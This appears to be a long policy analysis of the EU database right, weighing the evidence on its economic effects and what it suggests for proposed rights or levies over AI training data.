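Payments for training could encourage new works, but only if they are large enough to change someone's decision. If a novel costs its author 100 and will earn 90, a training payment of 2 does not get it written. At the levy rates that Mistral proposed, payments would probably be similarly small for most people. A sceptic would therefore predict that a new right would produce little new work and raise costs for everyone who builds on existing work. CopyBuzz, a campaign site on copyright, concludes more generally that additional rights usually benefit the bigger players. In AI, these might include the largest developers, which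 can afford licences and lawyers that a university or a start-up cannot.

A right over AI training data might also fail to pay its holders. Boiko (2026) observes that database makers have robust rights on paper, but that it remains highly uncertain whether they can enforce them against large-scale automated collection or earn money from them. Boiko is not writing as a sceptic and regards this as a gap in compensation. The observation still suggests that another right may change little unless someone can enforce it.

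The forecast fits some proposals better than others. Parliament's right to refuse training is a property rule, so the sceptics' objections to blocked reuse apply to it directly. Open Future's remuneration right is close to Reichman and Samuelson's automatic licence, because developers could use open web material as long as they paid. Maurer's doubts about setting the fee would still apply. The single-source problem would mostly not arise for individual works, since a developer that cannot license one photographer's pictures can train on another's. It could arise if one collective body licensed nearly all of them.

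### From "no proven effect" to "no effect"

The Commission's 2005 evaluation called the right's economic impact on database production "unproven". This is a weaker claim than that the right did nothing, though sceptics sometimes treat the two as the same. The right could have added some databases while other forces removed others, leaving the count flat. *Is the Sui Generis Right a Failed Experiment?* (Herr 2008) lists several explanations that the evidence did not separate. A country with few speakers of its language may be able to absorb only so many databases, and producers in English may do better regardless of the law. Economic incentives may not matter much to database production, or a consistent policy may matter more than a protective one.

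The American side of the experiment has a similar weakness. Boyle says most federal appeals courts had already refused to protect unoriginal compilations before *Feist*, while Beunen says American courts granted copyright on a low threshold until then. If Boyle is right, the industry grew for a long time without protection, but *Feist* changed little, so what followed is a weak test of removing protection. If Beunen is right, the 1991 ruling is a better test, but some of the earlier growth happened under copyright protection.

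So the right may have had a modest positive effect that was too small to show up in the data. But an effect that small is worth having only if the losses the right causes are also very small. With the same invented numbers, if the right added 100 databases to a European total of about 3,000, at a gain of 20 each, the total gain would be 2,000. A loss of 80 on each of just 25 restaurant directories, fewer than 1% of the total, would cancel it.

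But nobody had measured those costs either. Boyle concedes that the evidence of harm to science is "merely suggestive", partly because it is hard to point to research that did not happen. Since both the benefits and the costs are uncertain, his conclusion depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof.

It was fairly clear who should carry that burden for databases, at least in countries where no comparable right had existed before, but it is less clear for AI training. Rightholders can say that copyright already forbade copying their work and that the 2019 text and data mining exception removed some of that protection, so defenders of the exception should have to justify it. The presumption against new monopolies clearly counts against a right over material that copyright never covered, but it is much less helpful in deciding how far an exception to an old right should extend.

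## The case that the database right says little about AI

Proponents and sceptics of AI training-data rights both cite the database right as evidence. On a third view, the two kinds of right are too different for the comparison to show much, because the database right let investors in collections forbid copying, while several of the AI schemes would pay authors out of developers' revenue. If this view is right, proponents cannot rely on database makers' satisfaction with their right, and sceptics cannot rely on the lack of growth in the number of databases, which is a weak statistic in any case.

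The strength of this argument depends on the kind of AI right. The table compares the database right with three others: an exclusive right over training, such as Parliament wants; a remuneration right, such as Open Future wants; and a right in AI outputs or datasets, which would belong to the people who make or use AI.

| Feature | Database right | Exclusive right over training | Remuneration right | Right in AI outputs or datasets |
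|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Induce investment | Give creators control and bargaining power | Share AI revenue | Induce investment |
| Holder | The compiler who took the risk | Authors, performers, publishers | The same, through collecting societies | AI developers and users |
| Payer | Customers and reusers | Developers who want a licence | Every developer selling in the region | Anyone who wants to copy the output or dataset |
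| Power to forbid | Yes, for substantial parts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Subject matter | Collections, including bare facts | Works mostly in copyright already | The same works | Material often outside copyright |
| Territorial trigger | Copying or supplying the data in the EU | Training in the EU, or supplying the model there | Supplying the model in the EU | Copying or supplying the material in the EU |
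| Other protection | Contracts, passwords, frequent updates | Copyright, opt-outs, paywalls | The same, but little of it brings payment | Secrecy and contracts |
| Affected market | A specialist information industry | The creative sector and everyone who uses AI | The same | The AI and data industries |

### Paying people without getting more work from them

The most important difference is purpose. The Commission wanted firms to build databases that they would not otherwise have built, so counting databases was a reasonable way to judge the right. A remuneration right can achieve its purpose without increasing the number of works created. Global Legal Post's *‘Blistering’ EU report calls for copyright reform* describes a 2025 study for Parliament that recommended a statutory payment to close the "value gap" between creators and developers. Such a scheme is better judged by how much it collects,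 how much goes on administration and who gets the rest than by its effect on production.

Creators can earn more even as people stop buying their work, as Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) show with an economic model in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*. In the model, a platform sells photographers' pictures alongside an image generator trained on them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it costs the weaker of two photographers 30 a year to stay on the platform. If the platform pays nothing for training data, it has to keep pictures cheap enough for her to earn 30 from sales, or she will leave and take her data with her. If the law instead gives her a share of the AI revenue worth 40, the platform can raise the price of human pictures until nobody buys hers, and she will still stay because that share exceeds her costs by 10.

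In the model, both photographers end up better off and total surplus rises, but consumers lose because the platform charges more for human work. This result depends on the platform needing to keep one of the photographers. A developer that scrapes the open web doesn't need to keep her, because it still has its copies if she stops. The model also treats the quality of each photographer's work as fixed, so it cannot show whether payment leads to new work.

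But only people who argue from fairness can use this defence. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, an analysis for Parliament's legal affairs committee, argues that copyright exists to encourage future works and should not protect the income from old ones. He counts transfers as neutral for welfare but the cost of making them as a loss. He still recommends paying creators because he thinks AI will need a steady supply of new human work, but that reason holds only if the payments lead to such work.

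In its *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the European Parliament's legal affairs committee similarly asked for payment that would provide the resources for European creative production "to thrive". Anyone who defends the right in those terms has accepted that it should be judged by its effect on production.

### Who holds the right and who pays

A database maker is usually a firm that compares costs with expected revenue. Money appears to motivate authors too, though perhaps less, since they also write for status or self-expression. Peukert cites evidence that artists spend more time on their art when they expect to earn more from it, and that the parts of Italy that received copyright through Napoleon's export of French law went on to produce more and better operas. This evidence raises the forecast.

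The history of copyright extensions gives less reason to expect new work. When Britain lengthened copyright in 1814 and the United States did so in 1998, prices rose and little or no additional work followed. A training-data right would add to protection that authors already have, so these extensions may be a better precedent than the operas, and perhaps than the database right. The comparison is imperfect because a longer copyright pays off decades later, while a training payment would arrive fairly soon.

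Who holds the right also affects who gets the money. A database maker keeps what it earns, but publishers take a large share of copyright income, according to Peukert. An author's right could therefore benefit authors less than the database right benefited makers.

Money from a remuneration right looks easier to collect than money from the 1996 database right. A database maker has to find each copier and then sue or license it, and Boiko notes that makers have rarely formed collecting societies. Their failure to earn much from AI is therefore weak evidence about a scheme in which the law requires a few large developers to pay a share of their revenue.

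The comparison with the database right probably understates the harm an exclusive right over training could do. Someone who wants to license the Lyon firm's restaurant directory needs permission from one firm, but a developer assembling a general training set would have to find millions of authors. Peukert cites estimates that about 13% of in-copyright books in the EU are orphan works, whose owners nobody can trace, and that clearing the rights in a work can cost 20 to 50 times as much as digitising it. Unless collective licences covered most works, a right to forbid training could block far more use than a right to forbid copying a directory.

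The size of the AI market increases both the harm a bad rule could do and the revenue a levy could raise. Peukert reports an estimate that Americans gained about $97 billion a year from AI beyond what they paid for it, when the industry's revenue was about $7 billion. By September 2025, known licensing deals between AI developers and content owners came to at least $300 million. The industry has grown since, but because users' gains were so much larger than its revenue, most of the loss would fall on users if a rule made models noticeably worse. The same growth would make even a small percentage levy worth collecting.

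### Territory and existing protection

The database right applies only to acts in the EU, but a company can infringe it there from a server elsewhere. Managing IP's *CJEU gives guidance on database jurisdiction in Sportradar ruling* covers a claim by Football Dataco, which said collecting its live match data cost about £600,000 a season. Football Dataco accused the German company Sportradar of using the data, which Sportradar sent to Britain from a server in Austria. The Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that sending data this way can infringe the right in the user's country if the sender is targeting the public there.

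That reasoning applies to a company that delivers the data to European customers, but it doesn't clearly apply to one that trains a model in Texas and sells access to it in Europe. In July 2026, a Munich court heard a claim by GEMA, the German music collecting society, against the music generator Suno. The court applied American law to the training in the United States and German law to what happened in Germany. The judgment is not final.

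The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats a chatbot's retrieval of press articles as an online use that EU law may regulate without breaching territoriality, and deals with training separately. A right triggered by access to the EU market would also reach training done outside the EU, so the database right's limited reach is a poor guide to how far such a right would extend.

But a wider reach would not necessarily favour Europeans. According to the EU chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), written by lawyers at Sidley Austin, foreign rightholders generally get the same protection as European ones where the copyright treaties apply. If a training-data right counted as copyright, American authors could claim a share of the money, whereas the database right excluded American makers by design. This would be fairer to authors and would weaken any regional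 advantage.

Authors have less existing protection than AI companies. Westlaw prospered by restricting access with passwords and contracts, but the photographer in Porto needs people to see her pictures, so the sceptics' point about American publishers only partly applies to her. An AI company is in Westlaw's position because it can keep its datasets and models on its own servers. The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment* (2022), written by outside experts, found that the database right had limited practical relevance and that companies usually settled matters by contract.

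The sceptics' forecast therefore best fits a right in AI outputs or datasets. Such a right would have the same purpose as the database right and the same power to forbid, and its holders would be equally able to protect themselves. Lawmakers have also shown little support for it. Parliament's committee insisted that content generated entirely by AI should stay unprotected, and the British government has proposed removing its rule giving copyright to computer-generated works.

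### Where the database right already covers AI

Under existing law, the database right can protect both AI developers' training datasets and the databases they scrape.

Lawyers assessing datasets start from the Court of Justice's 2004 rulings that money spent on obtaining, verifying or presenting data counts as investment, but money spent on creating it does not. Suppose a company in Lille gathers a million product reviews, removes the duplicates and checks the rest. It probably has the right in that collection, but not in another million reviews that it has a model write. Sidley's lawyers draw this line in the British chapter of Chambers' guide, where they warn that synthetic data, labels generated by a model and in-house annotations may all fall outside the right. *An Analysis of European Data and AI Regulations for Automotive Organizations* (2024) notes that the EU's Data Act also excluded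 machine-generated data from the right.

The lawyers treat embeddings similarly. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text or picture, so that software can find similar texts or pictures. A single embedding is unlikely to be protected by copyright, but an organised store of them may qualify for the database right if its maker invested enough in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents.

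Commentators disagree about whether the right covers weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, a post from January 2024, argues that weights can qualify, because software can look up each one individually and the Court has accepted that even a topographical map can be a database. Training appears to create the weights, which is a difficulty for this argument, but the post responds that training collects and organises information that was already in the data. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) also considers protection arguable, including for fine-tuned models, which are adapted through further training.

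By 2026 the lawyers were more doubtful that the database right covers AI models. *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), by the French law firm Dreyfus, concludes that a model generally falls outside the right because it does not consist of individually accessible data. It recommends trade secrecy instead, and Sidley's lawyers also point to trade secrets and contracts. Excluding models seems the better reading, since training sets the weights to values that appear nowhere in the data, and a single weight means almost nothing by itself.

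The argument for protection could also work against developers. If weights store the contents of a collection, they may also store a substantial part of somebody else's protected database. In November 2025, in GEMA's case against OpenAI, the Munich court found that a language model that has memorised song lyrics contains copies of them (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). The case is under appeal.

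If weights did qualify, substantial retraining might start a new term of protection. A developer established only in California would not have the right, and U.S. law would offer it little help either. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls protecting weights as a compilation in the United States "an uphill battle".

Database makers have had little success against scrapers so far. The Danish housing site BoligPortal sued ReData for scraping its listings and won an injunction in October 2025. BDK Advokati's *BoligPortal v. ReData* explains that the court counted the site's spending on its platform and on verifying and presenting the data as a substantial investment. An appeal court lifted the injunction in May 2026 because BoligPortal's opt-out was in ordinary language, which did not count as machine-readable. HLC lists a further appeal as pending.

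Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* includes two other cases. Dutch newspaper publishers invoked the database right against HowardsHome, a service that produced AI summaries, and lost because exceptions, including the one for text and data mining, covered the use. In Britain, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its database claim against the developer Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training took place there.

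Three cases are a small sample, and none of the database makers lost because its collection failed to qualify. The obstacles were the opt-out and territoriality, which also limit copyright holders. Rosati (2025), in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training*, recounts that the Council's draft of the text and data mining exception expressly covered the database right. The cases are therefore fairly direct evidence about how an exclusive right over training would work if the present exception stayed in place, but much weaker evidence about Parliament's plan, which would change the rules on opt-outs, proof and territory.

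### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics can accept most of these differences, because their case rests on features that the database right shares with the AI proposals. One is that the new right adds to existing protection. Authors already have copyright, and larger rightholders also have paywalls and contracts. Reported licensing deals are mostly between large rightholders and AI developers, so an exclusive right might strengthen those who can already bargain. This argument is weaker against a remuneration right that guarantees individual creators a share.

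As in 1992, lawmakers are considering a right before anyone has measured the need for it. They have more to go on this time, since Parliament commissioned Peukert's model and asked the Commission for a thorough assessment. But Peukert lists basic facts that nobody knows well, including how training data turns into value and how much new works cost to produce. He favours a statutory licence, in which a public authority sets the fee, under most of the assumptions he tried, but those are partly guesses.

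The hope of a regional advantage has also returned. Parliament's committee writes about technological sovereignty and a level playing field with foreign AI providers. A levy that applied equally to European and foreign developers would remove a disadvantage for the Europeans, but it seems unlikely to put them ahead.

The United States was a reasonable control for the database right, but it may be a less useful one for AI training. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) reports that American courts have reached divided outcomes under fair use, the flexible US copyright exception. There may therefore be no control country of similar size to compare with Europe. A levy would at least produce its own figures, because a collecting society has to record what it takes in and whom it pays. Evaluators of the database right had to count entries in a commercial catalogue.

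## Did the right increase investment in databases?

The main figures for judging the database right are entry counts from the Gale Directory of Databases, a commercial catalogue with industry statistics going back to the 1970s. There is no public register of databases to count instead. For its 2018 evaluation, the European Commission asked the industry for better figures and received none. The other evidence is a study of new firms and several surveys of database makers.

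### Counts of databases

The first official evaluation of the directive, the European Commission's *DG Internal Market and Services Working Paper* (2005), called the right's effect on production "unproven", based largely on Gale's counts of EU databases in 1998, 2001 and 2004. For the second evaluation, *Study in support of the evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC* (Fisher, Chicot and colleagues, 2018) extended these counts to 2013.

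| Year | European databases in Gale | Change since the previous row | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 3,092 | | |
| 2001 | 4,085 | +993 (+32%) | +9.7% |
| 2004 | 3,095 | −990 (−24%) | −8.8% |
| 2013 | 4,684 | +1,589 (+51%) | +4.7% |

The number of databases rose by almost a third in the three years to 2001, so an evaluation that year would probably have called the right a success. By 2004 all but three of the 993 added databases had gone. By 2013 the count was higher than in any earlier year in the table, although the Court of Justice had narrowed the right in November 2004. Since the verdict depends heavily on the year of evaluation, other factors must have been affecting the count.

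Some of the change in the figures may come from how they were compiled. The Commission reported a sharp increase between 2004 and 2008 and attributed it to traditional databases moving online. But in its chart comparing Europe with the United States, the older counts end in 2004 and the newer ones begin in 2008, with no figures in between, so the sharpest rise coincides with the switch from one set of counts to the other.

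The fall after 2011 is also doubtful evidence that production fell. Gale's counts for the United States and the world fell at about the same time, and Fisher and colleagues thought Gale's own data collection had probably influenced the declines.

A count of entries also mixes old databases with new ones. The number of databases that appeared each year would be much more useful, but Gale gave the year of first publication for only 4.3% of its entries. If that share held for Europe, it would cover about 200 of the 4,684 databases, spread over several decades. Fisher and colleagues plotted the dated entries and found that Europe and America followed a similar pattern from 1998 to 2006, when the right should have pulled Europe ahead. They could not tell whether the pattern was real or whether Gale had tried to collect a proportionate number of records from each region.

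### The new firms of 1998

The best evidence in the right's favour comes from Maurer, who is otherwise one of its critics. In 2001 he studied new entrants to the industry for Industry Canada, the Canadian government's industry department. He used Gale's data on 1,164 database providers in Canada, the United States, Britain, Germany and France between 1993 and 2001, and interviewed scholars, officials, lawyers and executives who knew the directive at first hand (design summarised in Onsrud 2001, *Database Protection and Academic Research*).

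Britain, France and Germany each had a sharp rise in new firms when they put the directive into national law in 1998, while the United States had none. Production also got a one-time boost, but from 1999 growth returned to its earlier rates. Commission officials spoke of very rapid growth at the time, but as far as Maurer and his co-authors could tell, they based this on one official's informal visits to websites and department stores.

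If the right worked, one would expect a temporary rise in new firms, though its critics tend to stress that the boost did not last. Suppose 100 projects would be slightly unprofitable without the right and slightly profitable with it. Firms would start them in the first year or two, and the rate of entry would then return to normal because the law had not changed again. But the total number of databases should stay 100 higher than it would otherwise have been.

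This makes the fall to 3,095 databases by 2004 more damaging to the case for the right than the end of the spurt. But the Commission treated 1998 as the level before the directive, although member states were due to adopt it by the start of that year. If Gale's 1998 count already included some of the new firms' databases, the true starting level was lower and part of the gain survived until 2004. If Gale took a year or more to list new databases, the Commission's comparison is about right.

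Britain's sharp spurt is hard to explain if the right caused it. British copyright already protected the labour of compiling a database, so British publishers gained much less from the directive than German ones and should have had little or no spurt. One explanation may be that British publishers gained protection on the continent in 1998, which would have mattered to those who exported.

On the same date, 1 January 1998, most member states opened their telecommunications markets to full competition, which should have made online databases cheaper to reach. A lawyer writing in 1994 had partly blamed expensive telecommunications for Europe's weakness. The new competition would explain a spurt in all three European countries, including Britain, and its absence in the United States. Maurer's data can't separate its effect from that of the database right, because both would have produced new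 firms in the same countries in the same year.

### What makers said

Surveys avoid this difficulty by asking makers directly why they invested, but they depend on who answers and how well they remember.

The Commission's first survey, in August and September 2005, went only to the European database industry, with a sample of 101. Most of those who replied believed that the right had brought legal certainty, reduced the cost of protecting databases, created business opportunities and helped with marketing. In their submissions, publishers argued strongly that the right was crucial to their continued success. But these benefits don't necessarily mean more investment in databases, since a publisher that saves on legal costs may pay the money to its shareholders instead of spending it on more data.

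The Commission accepted that publishers valued the right but wrote that the empirical evidence cast doubt on whether the industry needed it to thrive. It then asked for more evidence, with comments due by 12 March 2006, according to *Evaluation of EU rules on databases* (2006) by EDRi, the European digital rights association.

For the second evaluation, the European Commission held a public consultation between May and August 2017 that drew 113 replies, 67 of them from database owners. The Commission reports that 50.8% of the owners who answered thought the right had encouraged investment in advanced information processing or stimulated the production of databases. Among all respondents, 41.3% agreed and 45.2% disagreed.

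These percentages are based on only 67 owners, so half is at most 34 respondents. The gap between those who agreed and those who disagreed is no more than four. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random. Trade associations and businesses sent most of the replies from organisations, and six respondents from the transport sector gave identical answers.

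Most makers in the contractor's survey said that the directive had not influenced their decisions to invest in collecting or generating data, setting up a database or verifying its contents. More than half also said that the right had increased neither investment in EU databases nor the number produced. The Commission counted 105 responses from makers and users and 66 from experts, while Fisher and colleagues give 145 and 92 in their final report. They warn that the sample does not represent all makers and users.

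The two results can be reconciled, because an owner may believe that the right encourages investment in general without remembering any decision of its own that depended on it. The answers about owners' own decisions probably deserve more weight, because owners know more about their own budgets than about investment across the industry.

Even so, the surveys could miss a real effect. A firm that entered the business in 2003 has always operated with the right in place, so it may not notice the right's influence. Interviewers also can't reach a firm that closed in 2002. Users who answered the survey listed access to databases that would not otherwise have been available or created among the right's main benefits. But users are poorly placed to know this, because they can't see what a maker would have done without the right.

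Growth in databases doesn't show that the right increased investment. In the consultation, 93.1% of owners said that both the content and the number of their databases had increased over the previous ten years. But storage also became cheap and business moved online in those years, so almost every firm that handles information would probably have said the same.

### How much the figures can bear

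The directive was supposed to raise investment, but Gale lists products rather than spending. A database maker interviewed for the second evaluation pays its software engineers €2,000 a month and its data operators, who process entries by hand and check their quality, €300 to €400. If this firm hired ten more operators at €350, it would spend an extra €42,000 a year on the kind of work the directive rewards, but its count in Gale would not change. Splitting one database into five regional editions could raise its count by four at almost no cost.

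The EU total is also hard to interpret because some states met the deadline for adopting the directive at the start of 1998, while others took until 2001. If each adoption had caused a one-time rise, the total would have climbed in stages until 2001, which fits the table fairly well. However, the Commission noted that the count began to fall just as most of the 15 member states had finished adopting the directive. Any databases that the right had encouraged should not have disappeared then.

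But the dot-com crash began at that point, in 2000, and investors became much less willing to fund online businesses. Publishers were also moving from CD-ROMs to the web. When several discs were merged into one website, the database count could fall even as the publisher's spending rose. The crash or the move to the web could have hidden a positive effect of the right, and the boom before the crash could have created the appearance of one.

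Nobody can observe how European database production would have changed without the right. If production would have fallen by 35% between 2001 and 2004 without it, then a fall of 24% was a success. The United States is an imperfect comparison, and Europe's own past is little help. According to a Commission memorandum cited in *A drafting history and general overview of the Database Directive*, European production became significant only from the mid-1980s, so forecasters in 1998 had little more than a decade of figures to project from.

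The data still make a large and lasting effect look unlikely. If the right had permanently raised European production by a third, then without it Gale would have listed only about 2,320 European databases in 2004, a quarter fewer than in 1998, while American production grew considerably. The crash could hardly explain such a drop, since it hit American firms as well.

But a small effect, such as an extra 100 databases, would not have been visible in the count, because it changed by ten times as much in three years for reasons nobody has established.

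The official conclusions vary in strength. Fisher and colleagues at one point call it an "inevitable inference" from Gale's figures that the right had no positive quantitative effect, but they conclude that the evidence is scarce and inconclusive, which fits their data better. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC* (2018) concludes that the right had "no proven impact" on overall production, and the full evaluation advises caution about even this finding because there is so little evidence.

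In *A New Outlook on the Economic Dimension of the Database Protection Debate*, Bitton had also found that the empirical studies conflicted and could not resolve whether database makers needed protection. In 2022, outside experts studying reform of the directive for the European Commission reported that they still had little tangible evidence, and relied mainly on academic work and the opinions of people they consulted.

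### Why the effect may have been small

The right can only induce investment if it brings the maker more money, and many makers do not sell their databases. In the survey for the second evaluation, 63% of respondents made their databases freely accessible to the public, 24% produced them only for internal use, and about a quarter sold or licensed them. (These groups presumably overlap.) A railway company that publishes its timetable wants people to copy it, and a bank that keeps a database for its own staff can deny access to everyone else, so neither has much use for a right to forbid copying.

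Those who do sell also protect their databases in other ways. According to the European Commission, 72.1% of respondents to the 2017 consultation relied on contracts always or in most cases, 60% on copyright and 57.6% on the database right. More than half (58.2%) often used technical barriers such as paywalls. Contracts were especially common in commerce, where 78.6% of publishers and 80% of IT firms said they always used them, while 60% of respondents in the academic and research sector said they rarely used them. In the contractor's survey, 24 respondents reported high or moderate reliance on technical measures, 18 on contracts and 17 on the database right.

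The right is widely used, but firms have other defences against copying, so it can affect investment only through the protection it adds to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unrestrained copying would cost the Lyon firm 40 in lost sales of its restaurant directory, and that logins and subscriber contracts prevent 30 of that loss. The right can then save the firm at most 10. If the directory costs 100 to make and earns 110 with logins and contracts alone, the firm will build it anyway, and the right only raises its profit. It would change the decision only if the directory earned between 90 and 100 without the right.

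The Commission raised a fair objection to treating technical barriers as protection separate from the database right. EU law forbids breaking digital locks on a database only where copyright or the database right covers its contents. The right therefore gives the locks some of their legal force, and may deserve part of the credit for paywalls. In practice, though, a password stops most people whether or not bypassing it is illegal.

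Contracts can restrict users more when a database lacks the right. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled in a dispute between the airline Ryanair and PR Aviation, which had used data from Ryanair's website. It held that the directive's guarantees for users do not apply to a database that has neither copyright nor the database right. The maker of such a database can therefore use a contract to forbid copying even small parts, as far as national law allows, which the maker of a protected database cannot do. Losing the right might be a slight advantage for a firm whose customers all sign a contract.

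One of the main reasons makers valued the right was its protection against strangers who had signed no contract with them. But only 32% of makers in the contractor's survey reported a high or moderate benefit from it. Copying by strangers may have been a smaller problem for most makers than the debate suggests.

The right can also encourage investment only if makers expect it to protect their databases when they decide whether to invest. Over 40% of the respondents who both made and used databases had difficulty telling whether the right covered their own. The right requires a "substantial investment", which is a vague condition to budget around. The difficulty is worse for makers who produce their own data, because money spent on creating data has not counted towards the right since 2004. In the consultation, 98% of owners said they created content themselves.

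Fisher and colleagues found that a large share of database users, the people the right is supposed to deter, were unaware of the directive or unfamiliar with it, so they could infringe it without knowing. They inferred that makers could not be sure of protection and that many were reluctant to spend what was needed to get it. The library associations' federation, replying to the first evaluation, said that Europe had coped with the directive's very wide scope "by almost totally ignoring it" (EBLIDA's *Response to the European Commission on the evaluation of EU rules* (2006)).

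Experts consulted for the second evaluation said that contracts generally ignore the right and that database makers mostly turn to it once a dispute has started. A right that a firm discovers only after its database has been copied may help in court, but it can't have influenced the decision to build the database.

The publishers may still be correct that the right was crucial to them. Makers and user-makers relied on it most for databases that they sold or licensed for a fee, which is the traditional business of publishers. The right quite possibly supported some projects in legal or scientific publishing and made no difference to most other makers. That would be consistent with the flat European total, since publishers are only part of the industry. A publisher could help to settle this by naming the projects it would have cancelled without the right and showing their budgets.

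### A better test

A convincing test would use data on what individual firms spent each year on obtaining, checking and presenting data, starting several years before 1998. It would compare member states that adopted the directive at different times. If spending rose from 100 to 120 between 1997 and 1999 in a country that adopted in 1998, and from 100 to 112 in a country that had not yet adopted, the estimated effect would be 8, the difference between the two increases. This method, called difference-in-differences, would remove the effect of the move to the web, provided it affected both countries equally.

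The investigator could then test the theory's predictions that the effect would be larger in Germany than in Britain, larger for databases on sale than for free ones, and larger for databases of facts gathered from outside than for by-products such as fixture lists.

The 2004 rulings allow the same test in reverse, because they removed protection from many by-product databases. If the right had sustained spending on those databases, that spending should have fallen after the rulings. The Commission observed that football leagues still make fixture lists and racing companies still make racing data. This evidence is useful, but it covers the databases that needed the right least. There is no equivalent test for databases of gathered facts, because nobody has withdrawn the right from them.

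The design has weaknesses. Firms knew from 1996 that the right was coming and could have invested early. Under Article 11, a publisher in a late-adopting country already qualified for protection in the countries that had adopted the right, so the two groups were not fully separate. It may also be too late to find the data, because company accounts seldom show database spending separately and many firms from the 1990s no longer exist.

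Registration would have made this question much easier to answer. Fisher and colleagues suggested cutting the right's term to five years and letting makers renew it indefinitely, as long as they register and deposit the database. They proposed this to help users, but it would also let investigators see which databases makers thought worth registering and, if renewal carried a modest fee, how many makers thought the right was worth paying for. Economists studying patents already benefit from having a register.

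### What to record before an AI right begins

Lawmakers can still collect the figures before a training-data right begins. The database directive took about six years, from the Commission's first proposal in 1992 to the start of 1998. If the Commission proposes a training-data right in early 2027 and the process takes as long, the right would begin in about 2033, leaving time for several annual surveys.

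Those surveys alone would start too late, because generative AI has already changed the market for creative work. A baseline that starts in 2027 would include several years of its effects, so investigators would have to reconstruct earlier figures from tax and social security records, ideally back to before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They would need at least the following:

- what publishers, studios and record labels spend each year on new human work, including fees to freelancers;
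- the earnings and working hours of individual creators by occupation, including those who leave it;
- what AI developers pay for content, with training and retrieval recorded separately, and how much reaches authors rather than publishers;
- how many rightholders already use opt-outs, paywalls and contracts, and what income these bring;
- the same figures for some countries that are not planning such a right.

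Counting works would be an even worse way to judge a right over AI training data than counting databases was for the database right, because anyone can now produce thousands of pictures or songs in a day. A rise in the number of songs on a streaming service might mean that musicians were prospering or that they had been replaced, whereas spending on human work would show which had happened.

The occupations matter because AI affects some much more than others. If payments for training lead to more work, illustrators and translators, whose work developers can use and imitate, should gain compared with stage actors, whose live performances are harder to replace. Comparing occupations within one country would be useful if few suitable foreign countries remain without a right of their own.

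A levy can be tested more cleanly than an exclusive right because the fund's managers decide who receives the money. If Mistral's proposed fund had 1,000 good applications and could support 500, its managers could choose the recipients by lottery and later compare how much new work the winners and losers produced. This would show fairly directly whether payments lead to more creation. Finding out whether the levy itself slowed down AI developers would require separate figures on their investment and the models they offer in Europe.

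Lawmakers should also say in advance how large an increase in investment would justify the right, and by when. In its 2005 evaluation, the Commission called the right's economic impact "unproven", which was compatible with every option it listed, from repealing the whole directive to leaving it alone. If lawmakers only want to pay creators fairly, they would need a threshold for payments instead and would not need the lottery.

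## Did the right change where the industry located?

The directive reserves the database right for European makers, so it could have moved the industry towards Europe without raising total investment. An American publisher had a reason to set up in Europe, because it could not otherwise use the right against people who copied its databases there. A publisher that was already European could stop others from copying its databases in its home market, while its American competitors could not. Either effect should have raised Europe's share of the world's databases, as the Commission hoped when it set out to close the gap with the United States.

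### Europe's share of the world's databases

Europe's share of the entries in the Gale Directory fell from 33% in 2002 to 24% in 2004, while the United States' share rose from 62% to 72%. The directory is a weak measure of investment, for the reasons given earlier, but it is the main source on location.

| Year | Europe | United States | American entries per European entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 33% | 62% | 1.9 |
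| 2004 | 24% | 72% | 3.0 |
| 2013 | 4,684 entries | 14,604 entries | 3.1 |

The market shares the Commission cited in 1992 work out at 2.2 American databases for each European one. That figure comes from a different sample, so the comparison is rough, but the gap the right was supposed to close was probably wider fifteen years after the right took effect than before anyone proposed it.

The European counts help to show whether Europe's share fell because Europe lost databases or because the United States gained them. Europe had 3,095 entries in 2004. If that was 24% of the total, the directory listed about 12,900 databases, of which about 9,300 were American. If Europe's count in 2002 was still close to the 4,085 of 2001, the American count that year was about 7,700. On these assumptions, Europe lost about 1,000 entries in two years while the United States gained about 1,600. To keep a 33%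 share in 2004, Europe would have needed about 4,800 entries, some 1,700 more than it had.

The right is therefore very unlikely to have drawn much database production to Europe, unless something else was driving even more out. A small effect is quite possible. If thirty American publishers had each opened a European office and listed three databases there, they would have added 90 entries, too few to notice among swings of a thousand.

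The American count grew by about 57% between 2004 and 2013 and the European count by 51%, so the ratio barely changed. In November 2004 the Court of Justice had excluded much by-product data from the right. If the right had been attracting production to Europe, Europe might have lost ground after the ruling. There is little sign of that, but this is a poor test, partly because the older and newer counts may not be comparable. The ruling also mostly affected data such as football fixtures, and football leagues cannot move to another continent to get better protection.

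The counts also can't show who owns a database or where people compile it. LexisNexis, for example, was an American service owned by the Anglo-Dutch publisher Reed Elsevier. If such a service were sold to an owner across the Atlantic, the region it counts towards might change, depending on how the directory assigns regions, but its staff might stay where they are.

Location might explain why Britain had a sharp rise in new firms in 1998, even though its copyright law already protected the labour of compiling a database. The directive also raised Britain's copyright threshold for databases. Under the copyright treaties, American compilers had been entitled to the same protection in Britain as British ones. Now they had no protection for new databases that failed the stricter test unless they also had a European company. Some may have opened one in London, where they could work in English.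 This is a guess, which could be checked by looking up the parent companies of the British firms that appeared in 1998.

### What an American publisher had to do

Eligibility under Article 11 depends on where a company is formed and run, not on who owns it. An American publisher can therefore set up a subsidiary in Dublin and hold the right through it, provided the subsidiary is the database's real maker and has a genuine link with a member state's economy. The publisher could instead find a European partner to finance the database and hold the right.

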